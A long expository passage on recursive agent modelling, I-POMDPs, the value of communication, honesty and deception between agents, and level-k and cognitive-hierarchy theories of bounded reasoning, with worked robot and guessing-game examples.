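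In the robot example, R1 needs only a list of two policies for R2, "go to P2" and "stay put", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, to make the same choice as it would with the full recursive structure. But RMM derived those policies from R2's payoffs and from what R2 could see. If an observation from P2 became worthless to R2, R1 would predict with a recursive model that R2 stays put even if it sees P2. With a fixed list, R1 would still expect R2 to go there until R1 had seen otherwise. Nested models are therefore most useful when an agent meets partners or situations that its designer couldn't list in advance.

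Tests of I-POMDP solvers give little evidence of how often that happens, because they mostly compare one solver with another. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) addressed the question more directly with a sampling method that learns another agent's intentional model from observations. The paper reported better results with intentional models on both the tiger game and a drone problem. One NIPS reviewer called the results "rather inconclusive" and pointed out that the paper had no standard baselines.

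## When is it worth telling another agent something?

A good model of R2 lets R1 adapt to what R2 will do. R1 can also change what R2 will do, and the cheapest way may be to tell it something. RMM treats a message as one more action, which alters what the agents know but leaves the physical world as it was. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee define its value to the sender as:

value of message = best expected payoff after sending it − best expected payoff without it

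Before sending a message, R1 works out whether it is worth sending. It copies its recursive model structure, changes the copy as the message would change it, solves both versions and compares the results. A message that changes no decision has no value, even if it tells the listener something new. If two agents are assembling a bicycle in a garage, telling the partner where the front wheel is may help both of them, but telling it the temperature of Alpha Centauri won't.

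### Telling R2 about P2

Suppose R1 can tell R2 that P2 exists and is twice as high as P1. Assume that the message is certain to arrive, that R2 will understand and believe it, and that R2 will still have no idea what R1 is going to do. R1 then discards the model in which R2 is unaware of P2. In the remaining model, R2 goes to P2, so R1 can drive to P1 and get 5 instead of 2. The message is therefore worth 3 to R1, which should stay silent only if sending it reduces its payoff by more than 3.

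The message is worth less if R2 probably knows already. If p is again the probability that R2 can see P2, the message is worth 3 for any p up to 0.25 and 4(1 − p) above that, so its value is 2 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

The assumption that R2 has no idea what R1 will do is the weakest of the three, because R2 has just learned that R1 knows about P2. If R2 works out where R1 would go if it had no forecast, it concludes that R1 would go to P2, and so it stays away from P2. R1 then drives to P1 alone and gets 1, less than if it had kept quiet. R1 can avoid this by also telling R2 that it is going to P1.

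R1 could also announce a plan without describing the terrain. If R1 says it is going to P2, R2 is indifferent between moving and staying put, whether or not it can see P2. Under the tie rule, R2 then goes to P1 half the time, which raises R1's expected payoff at P2 from 2 to 3. The announcement is therefore worth 1, but only because of the tie rule. If R2 always stayed put when indifferent, the announcement would be worth nothing.

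In another of Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's scenarios, announcing a plan is worth more to R1 than stating a fact. R2 can certainly see P2, but R1 is disguised as a bush, and the disguise has an even chance of fooling R2. P1 is also a sunny spot, worth an extra 2 to R2 if R2 has a solar panel. If R2 sees a bush, it expects the bush to stay still and goes to P2. If R2 sees a robot, it expects the robot to head for P2, so it goes to P1 or stays put. Without communication, R1's best choice is P1, which brings it 5 or 1 with equal probability, or 3 on average. If R1 announces that it is going to P1, R2 goes to P2 in every case and R1 gets 5, so the announcement is worth 2, compared with 0.5 for telling R2 "I am not a bush".

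### When messages get lost

In 1991 Gmytrasiewicz and colleagues had already allowed for unreliable channels. If the message about P2 arrives with probability r, R2 goes to P2 with probability 0.1 + 0.9r, and going to P1 is worth 1.4 + 3.6r to R1. The message is therefore worth 3.6r − 0.6 if r is above 1/6. Below that, R1 goes to P2, as it would have without the message, and the message is worth nothing.

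Announcing that R1 is going to P2 is worth r, which makes it a better message than describing P2 when r is below about 0.23. R1 gains from describing P2 only if it then takes the risk of acting as though R2 heard, whereas the announcement fits what R1 was going to do anyway.

An acknowledgement matters when the listener's best action depends on whether the sender thinks its message got through. Suppose R2 can see P2 and radios R1 to say so, and R1 receives the message but R2 doesn't know that it arrived. If R2 thinks the message was probably lost, it expects R1 to go to P2 and stays away. R1 then does best by going to P2, for an expected payoff of 3. An acknowledgement that is sure to arrive sends R2 to P2 and R1 to P1, for a payoff of 5, so it is worth 2. If R2 thinks the message probably arrived, it is already going to P2 and the acknowledgement is worth nothing.

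Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee put the dividing line at a 1/6 chance that the message arrives, because they have R2 model a single R1 with a blended estimate of what R2 can see. But R1 knows whether it has heard from R2, so R2 should model two possible R1s, one that got the message and is going to P1 and one that didn't and is going to P2. This moves the dividing line to 1/4.

Sending an acknowledgement that may get lost can leave the sender worse off. If it arrives with probability r, R1 expects 1 + 4r from going to P1 and 3 − r from going to P2. For any r between 0 and 0.5, both are below the 3 that R1 would expect from staying silent, and at r = 0.4 the loss is 0.4. Without the acknowledgement, R1 can count on a badly informed R2 to keep away from P2, but sending it makes R2 harder to predict. Information that an agent receives for its own use can't do this kind of harm, because the agent can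 always ignore it.

Each further acknowledgement changes a deeper layer of the recursive structure. The two generals can never stop exchanging acknowledgements because they want a guarantee, whereas an RMM agent stops when the next one would not change anyone's action enough to be worth sending.

### Lies, payments and threats

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee examined lying in a 1993 paper, *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust among Communicating Autonomous Agents*. The value formula applies to false messages as well as true ones, so a sender that cares only about its own payoff will lie whenever a lie has the highest value.

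In the original example R1 has no reason to lie, because both robots do best if they split up. Their interests diverge in the variant where an observation from P2 is worth nothing to R2. R2 then stays put whether or not it knows about P2, so telling it the truth leaves R1 with 2. If R1 falsely says that P2 is worth 4 to R2 as well, and R2 believes it, R2 goes there and R1 collects 5 from P1. R1 gains 3 by lying, and R2 gets 1 when it had hoped for as much as 5.

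A listener can protect itself by asking why the sender would say such a thing. Suppose R2 can't see behind the trees but thinks there is a 0.4 chance of a second point there, worth 2 and costing 1 to reach. R1 says there is one. An honest R1 would say so only if it were true, and a deceitful R1 would say so in any case. If d is the probability that R1 is deceitful, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the point exists as 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6d):

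| Probability that R1 is deceitful | Probability that the point exists | R2's expected gain from going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

R2 should go if d is below 2/3. If R2 is certain that R1 is deceitful, the message doesn't change R2's original hunch.

R2 can estimate d from R1's payoffs. On a shared mission, R1 gains nothing by sending R2 to an empty spot, and sending the message lowers R1's own payoff, so R2 can believe the message. Durfee and colleagues note that an R1 that enjoyed sending R2 on pointless trips could lie successfully if R2 didn't know about this preference.

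When the robots' interests diverge, R1 has honest options too. R2 gets 2 if it stays put while R1 goes to P1, but only 1 if it goes to P2. If the robots can transfer payoffs, R1 can give R2 1 in return for going to P2, which leaves R1 with 4. Otherwise, R1 can threaten not to go to P1 unless R2 goes to P2. If R2 believes the threat, it will go, because it gets 1 for going and 0 for staying.

Durfee and colleagues observe that threats are hard to believe because they typically commit the sender to something it would rather not do when the time comes. Their example doesn't have this problem, because if R2 stays put, R1 prefers P2 to P1 by 2 to 1, so the message works more like a warning. The harder requirement is that R1 must wait to see what R2 does, whereas RMM's payoff matrices treat the two choices as simultaneous.

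### Questions, orders and protocols

The value formula alone gives R1 no reason to answer a question, because R2's wish to know something doesn't affect R1's payoff. Durfee and colleagues explained why R1 would answer by including the cost of sending messages. Suppose a single tree stands between R2 and P2, so p is 0.99, and a message costs 0.1. Telling R2 about P2 is worth only 0.04, so R1 keeps quiet. Then R2 asks whether there is anything behind the tree. R1 concludes that R2 can't see P2, and its own expected payoff drops from 4.96 to 2. Telling R2 is now worth 3, or 2.9 after the cost, so R1 answers.

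In their 2001 article, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee treat a question simply as an admission of ignorance, since saying "I cannot see through the tree" has the same effect on R1 as asking. R2 also benefits from the admission. It thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a second point exists, so going to look is worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. Asking is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3, because R2 then makes the trip only if R1 confirms that the point exists. R2 can rely on the reply because R1 would gain nothing by answering if it knew of no second point, and so would stay silent.

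An order can save the listener time spent thinking, so an agent that hears "Duck!" may do better to obey at once than to work out the best response too late. It should obey if the expected payoff from obeying exceeds the expected payoff from deciding independently minus the loss from the time and effort of deciding. Neither paper turns this rule into a calculation, because RMM had no developed account of how an agent should reason about its own reasoning. Obeying also makes more sense if the sender knows more about the situation than the listener.

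Protocols might come from exchanges like these. Searching every possible dialogue would take far too long, so an agent that has found a good one should store it and reuse it in similar situations. Durfee and colleagues expected patterns such as question and answer, or bidding for work as in the Contract Net, to become protocols in this way. Agents could then replace a protocol that failed. Seven years later, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee still listed the step from single messages to protocols as future work.

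### Comparing the calculation with people's choices

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001) also tested whether people choose the messages that RMM recommends. They showed 32 engineering and computer science students four simple air-defence scenarios, each with two missiles, and asked which of six options (five messages or silence) was best for one battery.

In the first scenario, missile A had a warhead of 500 and missile B one of 100. Without a message, the battery expected its partner to fire at A with probability 0.78 and at B with probability 0.15, and its best shot, at A, was worth 30.8. If it announced that it would fire at A, the probability that the partner would fire at B rose to 0.92 and the shot at A was worth 38.1. The announcement was therefore worth 7.3, and 24 of the 32 students chose it. Announcing an attack on B was worth −1.3.

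In the second scenario, bad weather probably hid the larger missile from the partner. The best message reported that missile, and 22 students chose it. In the third, the partner might have run out of short-range interceptors. The best message promised to intercept the missile that only those interceptors could reach, and 27 students chose it. In the fourth, no message was worth sending, but the students still slightly preferred to talk. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that people may talk partly to keep up a social bond.

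They then let one battery send a message before each round of the seven-missile test. These are the average expected damages, with the reduction from the same team's result without messages:

| Battery 1 and battery 2 | Both fully working | Reduction | Battery 2 long-range only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMM and RMM | 652 | 65 | 787 | 65 |
| RMM and human | 718 | 79 | 843 | 20 |
| Human and RMM | – | – | 816 | 80 |
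| Human and human | 710 | 90 | 908 | 89 |

Messages helped the all-human teams more than the RMM teams. When both batteries worked, every team that could communicate fired at six different missiles in every run, so no team wasted a shot. The RMM team still beat the human team by 58. That is not much more than a lone RMM battery's lead over a lone human, so better communication probably explains little of the RMM team's lead.

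In two of the runs, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also compared the predicted value of the RMM team's messages with the damage the messages prevented. The prediction was 92 and the actual benefit 91.8 when the missiles were spread out. When the missiles were bunched in front of one battery, the prediction was 247 but the benefit was 356, because without messages the two batteries had happened to fire at the same missile.

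### Planning what to say

The RMM formula counts only a message's immediate effect, so it ignores what a liar may lose later. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, imagines a friend who says as a prank that it is 45°F outside when it is 60°F. The prankster enjoys seeing the victim in a warm coat, but may lose more by never being believed again. An agent has to plan over time to weigh the amusement against the lost trust.

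Gmytrasiewicz added messages to the I-POMDP, an idea he and Adhikari had outlined in 2019 in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*. In a *communicative I-POMDP*, an agent chooses an action and a message together at each step. A message gives a probability for something in the agents' interactive states, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6", and the sender need not believe it. Silence also counts as a message.

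When agent i hears from j, it updates its belief much as in an ordinary I-POMDP, but it also multiplies by the probability that j, under each model, would have sent that message. Gmytrasiewicz calls this factor the speaker's sincerity. It comes from j's payoffs, through a softmax rule like PsychSim's:

Pr(message, action | model of j) ∝ exp(λ × value of the combination to j)

The larger λ is, the more reliably j makes its best choice.

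In Gmytrasiewicz's example, two agents with shared interests play a tiger game in which each growl comes from the correct side only 60% of the time. Both hear a growl on the left, and each truthfully tells the other that it assigns probability 0.6 to the tiger being on the left. After a second growl from the left, agent i's probability rises to 0.77, the same as if it had heard three growls from the left without communicating. If the growls and messages continue this way, i reaches 0.94 at the fifth step, instead of the eighth without messages.

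The update also stops i from counting its own evidence twice. At the fourth step, j reports 0.77, which already includes what i told it. If i treated this report as entirely new evidence, it would jump to 0.94. Instead, i works out that only the second growl j heard is new, and moves to 0.88.

If i doubts j's motives, the same report has less effect. Suppose i's belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.5, and i thinks there is a 0.2 chance that j wants i to open the wrong door and so reports the opposite of what it hears. A first report of "left" then raises i's belief to 0.56 instead of 0.6. If the chance is 0.5, the report does not change i's belief, and above that it makes i think the tiger is more likely on the right. Agent i also learns about j from the report. If i is already 88% sure that the tiger is on the left and j reports "right", its probability that j is hostile rises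 from 0.2 to about 0.25. The rise is small because honest mistakes are common when hearing is this poor.

A cleverer enemy would tell the truth until a lie would benefit it most. Gmytrasiewicz advises out-thinking such an opponent, either with deeper nesting or by planning further ahead, but the 2020 paper leaves the details to later work. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) studied sincerity and deception in the same framework in *Telling Friend from Foe*.

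### Taking messages literally

A level-0 agent has no model of the sender, so it can't ask why somebody sent a message and has to take the words at face value. Gmytrasiewicz proposes that a level-0 listener move its belief part of the way towards whatever it hears:

new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × message

With β at 0.5, a listener with a belief of 0.5 that hears "0.77" moves to 0.635. With β at 1, as in the tiger example, it adopts the sender's figure. A level-0 speaker states its true belief with probability α and otherwise says nothing. Both α and β could rise with experience if sending or relying on messages had helped.

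The higher levels depend on this rule, because a level-1 speaker would have no reason to send messages if it expected level-0 listeners to ignore them. But the rule isn't Bayesian, and it makes level-0 listeners gullible, so lying looks more profitable to a level-1 speaker than it would if the listeners were sceptical.

Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz's *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (2023) replaced the fixed rule with learning. The listener counts how often it receives each message in each state of the world, as it might learn how often a noisy sensor is right. In the paper's worked example, the listener starts with no idea which of two states holds, or whether messages match the state always, half the time or never. Its own senses are right 85% of the time. It then receives an observation and a message that both indicate the first state.

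The listener's belief in that state becomes 0.85, the same as its senses alone would have given, so the listener has learned nothing about the world from the message. But its probability that the sender's messages always match the state has risen from 0.33 to 0.57, and its probability that they never do has fallen to 0.1. If the state now changes at random, the next message alone would give the listener a belief of 0.73 in the state that message reports.

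In tests on the tiger game, the listener's estimates came close to the true message frequencies within 30 steps. It also became more certain of the tiger's position than a listener that ignored messages, though greater certainty does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a sender could exploit the listener by telling the truth until it trusted the sender and then lying.

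An agent whose nesting is too shallow to model a deceiver cannot out-think it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) gives such an agent a defence that doesn't require working out what the deceiver is thinking. The agent checks whether any of its own models would have produced the other agent's behaviour, and treats a mismatch as a sign of manipulation. It can then switch to a defensive policy, which leaves a deceiver with less to gain.

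*Should I Trust You?* applies a related check to people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It translates proposed deals into logical form, then computes what each deal would bring the players, using estimates of how good each position is for each of them. Combining these figures with features of the text improved the detection of deceptive offers.

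## How does recursive modelling relate to level-k and cognitive-hierarchy theory?

An agent that negotiates with people needs some idea of how deeply they reason. Economists began to build theories of this shortly after RMM appeared, though the idea is older. In 1935 Oskar Morgenstern wrote that the chain of guesses people make about each other's reactions "breaks off comparatively soon" (quoted in Liu and Ziegler, *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, 2025). A year later John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Keynes thought that some investors reason to the third degree, anticipating what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that a few go further.

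Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson turned this idea into a theory that experiments could test. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994), they looked for such reasoning in people's choices. *On Players Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) proposed five types of player, which differ in how they model the others and how well they identify their best choice given that model. Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game appeared the same year, and Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published their cognitive-hierarchy theory in 2004.

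The two lines of work seem to have arisen separately. Stahl and Wilson's 1994 paper, Nagel's paper and the 2004 paper by Camerer and colleagues cite nothing by Gmytrasiewicz. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's 1995 paper cites Harsanyi, Aumann and Binmore but not Stahl, Wilson or Nagel, and ten years later Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi still cited none of the economists' models. All five papers, however, cite work by Binmore.

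### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the game that Nagel (1995) studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, a player could win by going a little lower.

Nagel proposed that players reason in a few steps, starting from 50. A player of degree 0 picks 50, which is either the average of a random choice or a number that stands out. A player of degree 1 expects the others to average 50 and picks two thirds of that, about 33. A player of degree 2 expects the others to pick 33 and picks 22, and a player of degree 3 picks 15. In general, a player of degree n picks 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. This formula ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of 16, including that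 effect would lower the degree 1 pick from 33.3 to 32.6.

Economists now call this a *level-k model*. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule that involves no strategic reasoning, often choosing at random. A level-k player, for any k above 0, believes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and plays a best response to that belief.

Game theorists usually analyse this game by deleting bad choices, which gives different numbers. Since the average can't exceed 100, no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on down to 0. Level-k instead starts from 50 and predicts a particular guess at each step. The difference is clearer if the target is four thirds of the average. No guess is then always worse than another, so none can be deleted, but a level-1 player still guesses 67, level 2 guesses 89, and every higher level guesses 100. With enough players,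 everyone picking 0 and everyone picking 100 are both equilibria of that game, and level-k reasoning leads to 100.

### Mixing the levels

In level-k theory, a level-3 player is sure that everyone else is at level 2, which is a strange belief for a sophisticated player. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this belief with a mixture. In a *cognitive hierarchy model*, a level-k player believes that the others are spread over levels 0 to k − 1 and best responds to that mixture. The player is right about the relative proportions of these lower levels but overlooks everyone at level k or above. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory and by people's tendency to overrate their own skill.

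The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, with a single parameter τ that equals the average level:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

The belief of a level-k player about level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k − 1). Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a good general value for τ. Level 1 is then 1.5 times as common as level 0, so a level-2 player gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses about 27. The two theories drift apart at higher levels:

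| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

A cognitive hierarchy player never guesses below about 22, however deeply it reasons, because it always assumes that some of the others are guessing at random. Its beliefs also become more accurate as its level rises, if the theory is right about the population, while a level-k player's beliefs become less accurate.

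This difference bears on a long-standing problem in RMM. In the bridge game, where two robots each choose a narrow bridge or a wide road, RMM's recommendation flips with every added layer. Level-k has the same defect, and Camerer and colleagues object to the similar cycles it produces in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market. Under the cognitive hierarchy with τ at 1.5, level 1 takes the road, level 2 takes the bridge, and every level from 3 up takes the road. Counting level 0, which splits evenly, 36% of the population takes the bridge. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each robot takes it with probability 1/3. Durfee, Lee and Gmytrasiewicz had tried in 1993 to make a single agent's nested predictions approach that figure. The cognitive hierarchy comes close to it for some values of τ, although nobody above level 0 chooses at random.

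### Translating the levels

RMM, I-POMDPs and the economists' theories use different labels for the same steps of reasoning:

| Economists' level | What the player does | RMM | I-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses at random | No-information model | Sub-intentional model |
| 1 | Best responds to random choice | One layer of payoff matrices above a no-information model | Strategy level 0, if the noise is uniform |
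| 2 | Best responds to level 1, or to a mixture of levels 0 and 1 | Two layers of payoff matrices | Strategy level 1 |
| 3 | Best responds to level 2, or to a mixture of levels 0 to 2 | Three layers | Strategy level 2 |

The I-POMDP labels are one lower because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-0 agent already solves a POMDP, while the economists' level 0 doesn't solve a problem at all. If the level-k model starts from random choice, the match also requires the noise to be uniform. In the tiger game, the level-0 I-POMDP agent expects the other to listen 80% of the time, so it matches a level-1 player in a level-k model with a different level 0, which the theory permits.

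R1, the robot looking for an observation point, is at level 2. It models R2 as assigning equal probabilities to R1's actions, which puts R2 at level 1. R1 doesn't know whether R2 can see P2, so it best responds to two possible level-1 players with different payoff matrices.

Without trees, the uncertainty disappears and R1 and R2 play an ordinary level-k game. At odd levels both robots go to P2. At even levels R1 goes to P1, while R2 either goes there too or stays put. So two robots whose levels are both odd or both even never divide the points between them. This is why they failed to coordinate in the earlier game without trees, where each had two layers of payoff matrices above a no-information model and so was at level 2.

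The agents do better under the cognitive hierarchy. A level-2 R2 gives weight 0.4 to an R1 that moves at random and 0.6 to one that goes to P2, so it puts the probability that R1 goes to P2 at 0.4/3 + 0.6 = 0.733. R2 stays away from P2 only if that probability is above 0.75, so it goes there, R1 goes to P1, and each gets 5. But if τ were above 1.67 instead of 1.5, the level-2 R2 would stay put and R1 would get 1.

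### Building either theory inside RMM

A designer can reproduce both theories in RMM by choosing the modelling probabilities. For level-k, each agent has a single model of the other with probability 1, and the chain ends in a no-information model after k layers of payoff matrices. For a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 agent assigns probability 0.4 to a no-information model of the other agent and 0.6 to an intentional model that itself ends in a no-information model. A level-3 agent assigns 0.28 and 0.41 to these two models and 0.31 to a third, which contains a level-2 agent's models and probabilities. Both RMM and Camerer and colleagues' cognitive-hierarchy model handle ties by dividing the probability evenly among equally good actions.

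The tree for a level-k player in cognitive-hierarchy theory contains 2ᵏ models, or 1,024 at level 10. In a symmetric game, only 11 of these are distinct, one for each level from 0 to 10, so a program can solve each level once and reuse the answer.

With several opponents, each of RMM's alternative hypotheses must describe all of them together. For example, if a level-2 agent thinks each of two opponents is independently random with probability 0.4 and level-1 with probability 0.6, it assigns 0.16 to two random players, 0.36 to two level-1 players and 0.48 to one of each. Camerer and colleagues found that cognitive-hierarchy theory fits some games better if level-1 players believe that all the random players will make the same random choice. RMM's formulas can't produce this belief directly, because they multiply separate predictions for each agent.

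The translation doesn't run as easily the other way. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy describe players who all know the game, and the only thing they may be wrong about is how the others think. RMM can express doubts about payoffs, knowledge and depth at once. Suppose there are trees again, R1 gives probability 0.1 to R2 seeing P2, and R1 also uses the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for R2's level. It then has four models of R2:

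| R2's view | R2's level | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of P2 | 0 | 0.36 | P1 or stay put, half each |
| Unaware of P2 | 1 | 0.54 | Stay put |
| Sees P2 | 0 | 0.04 | Any of the three, one third each |
| Sees P2 | 1 | 0.06 | P2 |

Going to P1 is worth about 1.29 to R1, going to P2 about 2.39 and staying put 0.68, so R1 still goes to P2.

Liu and Ziegler extend the economists' theory in this direction by turning levels into Harsanyi types. Every player above level 0 has the game's real payoffs. The level-0 type gets 0 whatever happens, so it is indifferent between its actions. In RMM, the tie rule would make an intentional model of such a player assign equal probability to each action, as the no-information model does. Random behaviour at the bottom of the hierarchy can therefore represent either an agent about which nothing is known or one that is indifferent to the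 outcome.

### Describing players and advising them

RMM is a method for choosing an agent's actions, whereas level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models are meant to predict what people will do. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that these models often predict people's first attempts at a game better than equilibrium does. The aims overlap because an RMM agent has to predict others before it can choose. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe their approach as using decision theory descriptively for the other agents and prescriptively for the agent itself.

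Camerer and colleagues come close to RMM's purpose when they ask how much more players would earn by best responding to cognitive-hierarchy forecasts than by following their own judgement. The gain was always positive, at 10% to 50% of what players could have gained by knowing in advance how the others actually played. Playing the Nash equilibrium helped less and sometimes lowered earnings. In the guessing game, for instance, the equilibrium choice is 0, which usually loses against ordinary people. Cognitive-hierarchy forecasts would give RMM a source it lacks for its modelling probabilities when the other agents are human strangers. The air-defence batteries might have done better with their student partners by using these forecasts than by assuming that the students maximised expected utility.

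The theories also differ in what happens after the first round. An agent using Bayes's rule would treat an opponent's guess as evidence of the opponent's level. For example, the agent might start with probabilities of 0.4 for a random player and 0.6 for a level-1 player. If the opponent picks 33 from the whole numbers up to 100, the probability of level 1 rises to over 0.99. If the opponent picks 34, the agent becomes certain that the guess was random, even if a level-1 player was off by one, because its level-1 model allows only 33.

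Stahl tried a different account of learning in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game* (1996). Players start with a tendency to use one of Nagel's steps and switch towards whichever steps have been earning more. This model fitted Nagel's data far better than the other learning models Stahl tried, and the data rejected a version in which players learned about the steps by Bayesian updating. This suggests that an I-POMDP agent playing against people shouldn't assume that they update as it does, though it doesn't count against I-POMDPs as a way to design agents.

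### Players who make mistakes

The trouble with the guess of 34 arises because both theories, like RMM, assume that every player above the bottom level always takes its best action. *Quantal response* drops this assumption. A player chooses every action some of the time, but chooses better actions more often. The usual formula is the softmax rule that PsychSim and communicative I-POMDPs use, which has a parameter λ. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches a best response.

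In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, everyone makes such mistakes and correctly predicts how often the others make them. Camerer and colleagues point out that their cognitive hierarchy model does the reverse: players above level 0 choose perfectly given their beliefs, but those beliefs are inaccurate.

RMM's graded formula of 1993 came close to this idea. When the formula returns the same probability it was given, each robot behaves as the other expects, as a quantal response equilibrium requires. In the bridge game with an exponent of 1, this happens when both robots take the bridge with probability 0.44. Durfee and colleagues regarded such values as steps toward the Nash equilibrium at 1/3, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey treated them as predictions, because real players make mistakes.

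An agent can also believe that others choose more or less accurately than it does. Georg Weizsäcker's version of quantal response has one λ for a player's own choices and another for the choices the player expects from others. If the first is infinite and the second is 0, the player best responds to random behaviour, which makes it a level-1 player. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) generalises this to a population in which players differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs and each underestimates how sharply the others do. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case. The paper's experiments found significant evidence that players respond imperfectly to payoffs and, in some games, that they underestimate the other players.

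Giving the level-1 model in the guessing game a finite λ would spread its prediction over the numbers near 33, so a guess of 34 would count as evidence for level 1 instead of against it. Camerer and colleagues left out this refinement because it adds a parameter and generally improved the fit only a little. An RMM agent that updates its models has a stronger reason to use it.

### Why does anyone stop?

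Saying that a player is at level 2 doesn't explain why it stops there. Liu and Ziegler distinguish two explanations that the theories usually don't separate. The player may be unable to think any further, or it may be able to but see no point because it believes that nobody else does. In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's method, R1 instead stops when it has no more information about R2 to model. The finite strategy level of an I-POMDP is closest to the first explanation, since its designers impose it to keep the computation manageable.

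Liu and Ziegler separate the two explanations by giving each player a level, which governs its beliefs about others, and a separate order of reasoning. They prove that a player must reason to at least order k to behave reliably as level-k theory predicts. They also find that very little can be predicted by assuming only that each player expects the others to be at lower levels, while leaving open both the proportions and what level 0 does. Even a high-level player might then do anything that is a best response to some belief, because it might believe that it faces a level-0 player, who could do anything. In the robot game without trees, these weaker assumptions rule out none of R1's or R2's actions. The precise predictions of both level-k theory and RMM therefore depend on what they assume about the bottom level.

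Other theorists have changed how beliefs are represented. Tomasz Strzalecki's 2014 model gives each player a finite depth and lets it hold any beliefs about players of lower depth, so level-k and the cognitive hierarchy become special cases. Strzalecki applied it to a version of the two generals' problem in which messages go back and forth automatically until one gets lost. In the standard analysis, the generals never attack, however many messages arrive, but players of bounded depth can coordinate after enough messages because they eventually can't follow what one more acknowledgement would mean. Willemien Kets extended Harsanyi's types to players with finite depth by limiting which events they can reason about. Such a player has no beliefs about levels beyond its depth, whereas RMM assigns equal probabilities there.

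In a 2016 model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, players choose how deeply to reason. A player keeps reasoning until the next step's value doesn't exceed its cost. The costs reflect the player's ability and the values depend on the payoffs, so the same person may reason more deeply when more is at stake. The player's action also depends on how far they think their opponent has reasoned. Someone who has worked out four steps but expects an opponent to manage only one will play at level 2.

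Camerer and colleagues had called for a theory of this sort and offered two reasons to expect it to work. First, the beliefs of successive levels in a cognitive hierarchy converge, so each further step changes less and is worth less. Second, in a price-setting experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, the best-fitting τ was 2.6 when misjudging the others was costly and 0.6 when it cost little.

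Vidal and Durfee's pruned search for the pursuit game also weighs each extension of a model against the computation it requires. The two rules differ mainly in how they value a step in advance. One version of Alaoui and Penta's model uses the most the player could gain by changing its current action, across all the opponent's possible actions. In the game without trees, a level-1 R1 plans to go to P2. That choice would lose it 3 if R2 went there too and nothing otherwise, so the next step is worth 3. Vidal and Durfee's rule uses a forecast from stored cases, which in the earlier example gave the same step an expected gain of only 0.6 before subtracting the effort of thinking. If that effort were equivalent to a loss of 2, R1 would take the step under the first rule but not the second.

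The first rule suits a person who has never seen the game, since it needs no forecast, but it can justify a lot of thought about unlikely events. For R1, the possible gain from more thought doesn't decline with depth. After the next step R1 is heading for P1, and it could still gain 3 by switching if R2 was also going there. Only a rising cost of thought would make R1 stop. If the third step cost 4, R1 would stop at level 2 and go to P1, but if all the payoffs doubled, it would take the third step and go to P2.

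The rules also have different uses. A program's designer can measure how long it takes to compute a matrix and write that time into the program. An economist has to infer from people's choices how much effort thinking takes, and only needs people to behave as if they had made the comparison. Vidal and Durfee's agent actually makes the comparison, which itself takes time.

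## How many levels do people use?

People who play a game for the first time mostly choose as if they reasoned one to three steps beyond a naive starting point. The evidence for this is fairly consistent, but researchers agree less about why people stop there and whether a person's depth of reasoning carries over from one game to the next.

### Guessing games

Nagel tested the guessing game on 166 people in groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The target was half the average for three groups, two thirds for four groups, and four thirds for three groups.

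In the first round, nobody in the sessions with targets of a half or two thirds picked the equilibrium number, 0. Almost half of the guesses in these sessions were close to step 1 or step 2 (about 33 and 22 when the target was two thirds), and only 6% to 10% were at step 3 or beyond. Deeper reasoning would not have helped, because with a target of two thirds the best guess was about 25, and a player who stopped at step 2 came closer than one who picked 15 at step 3.

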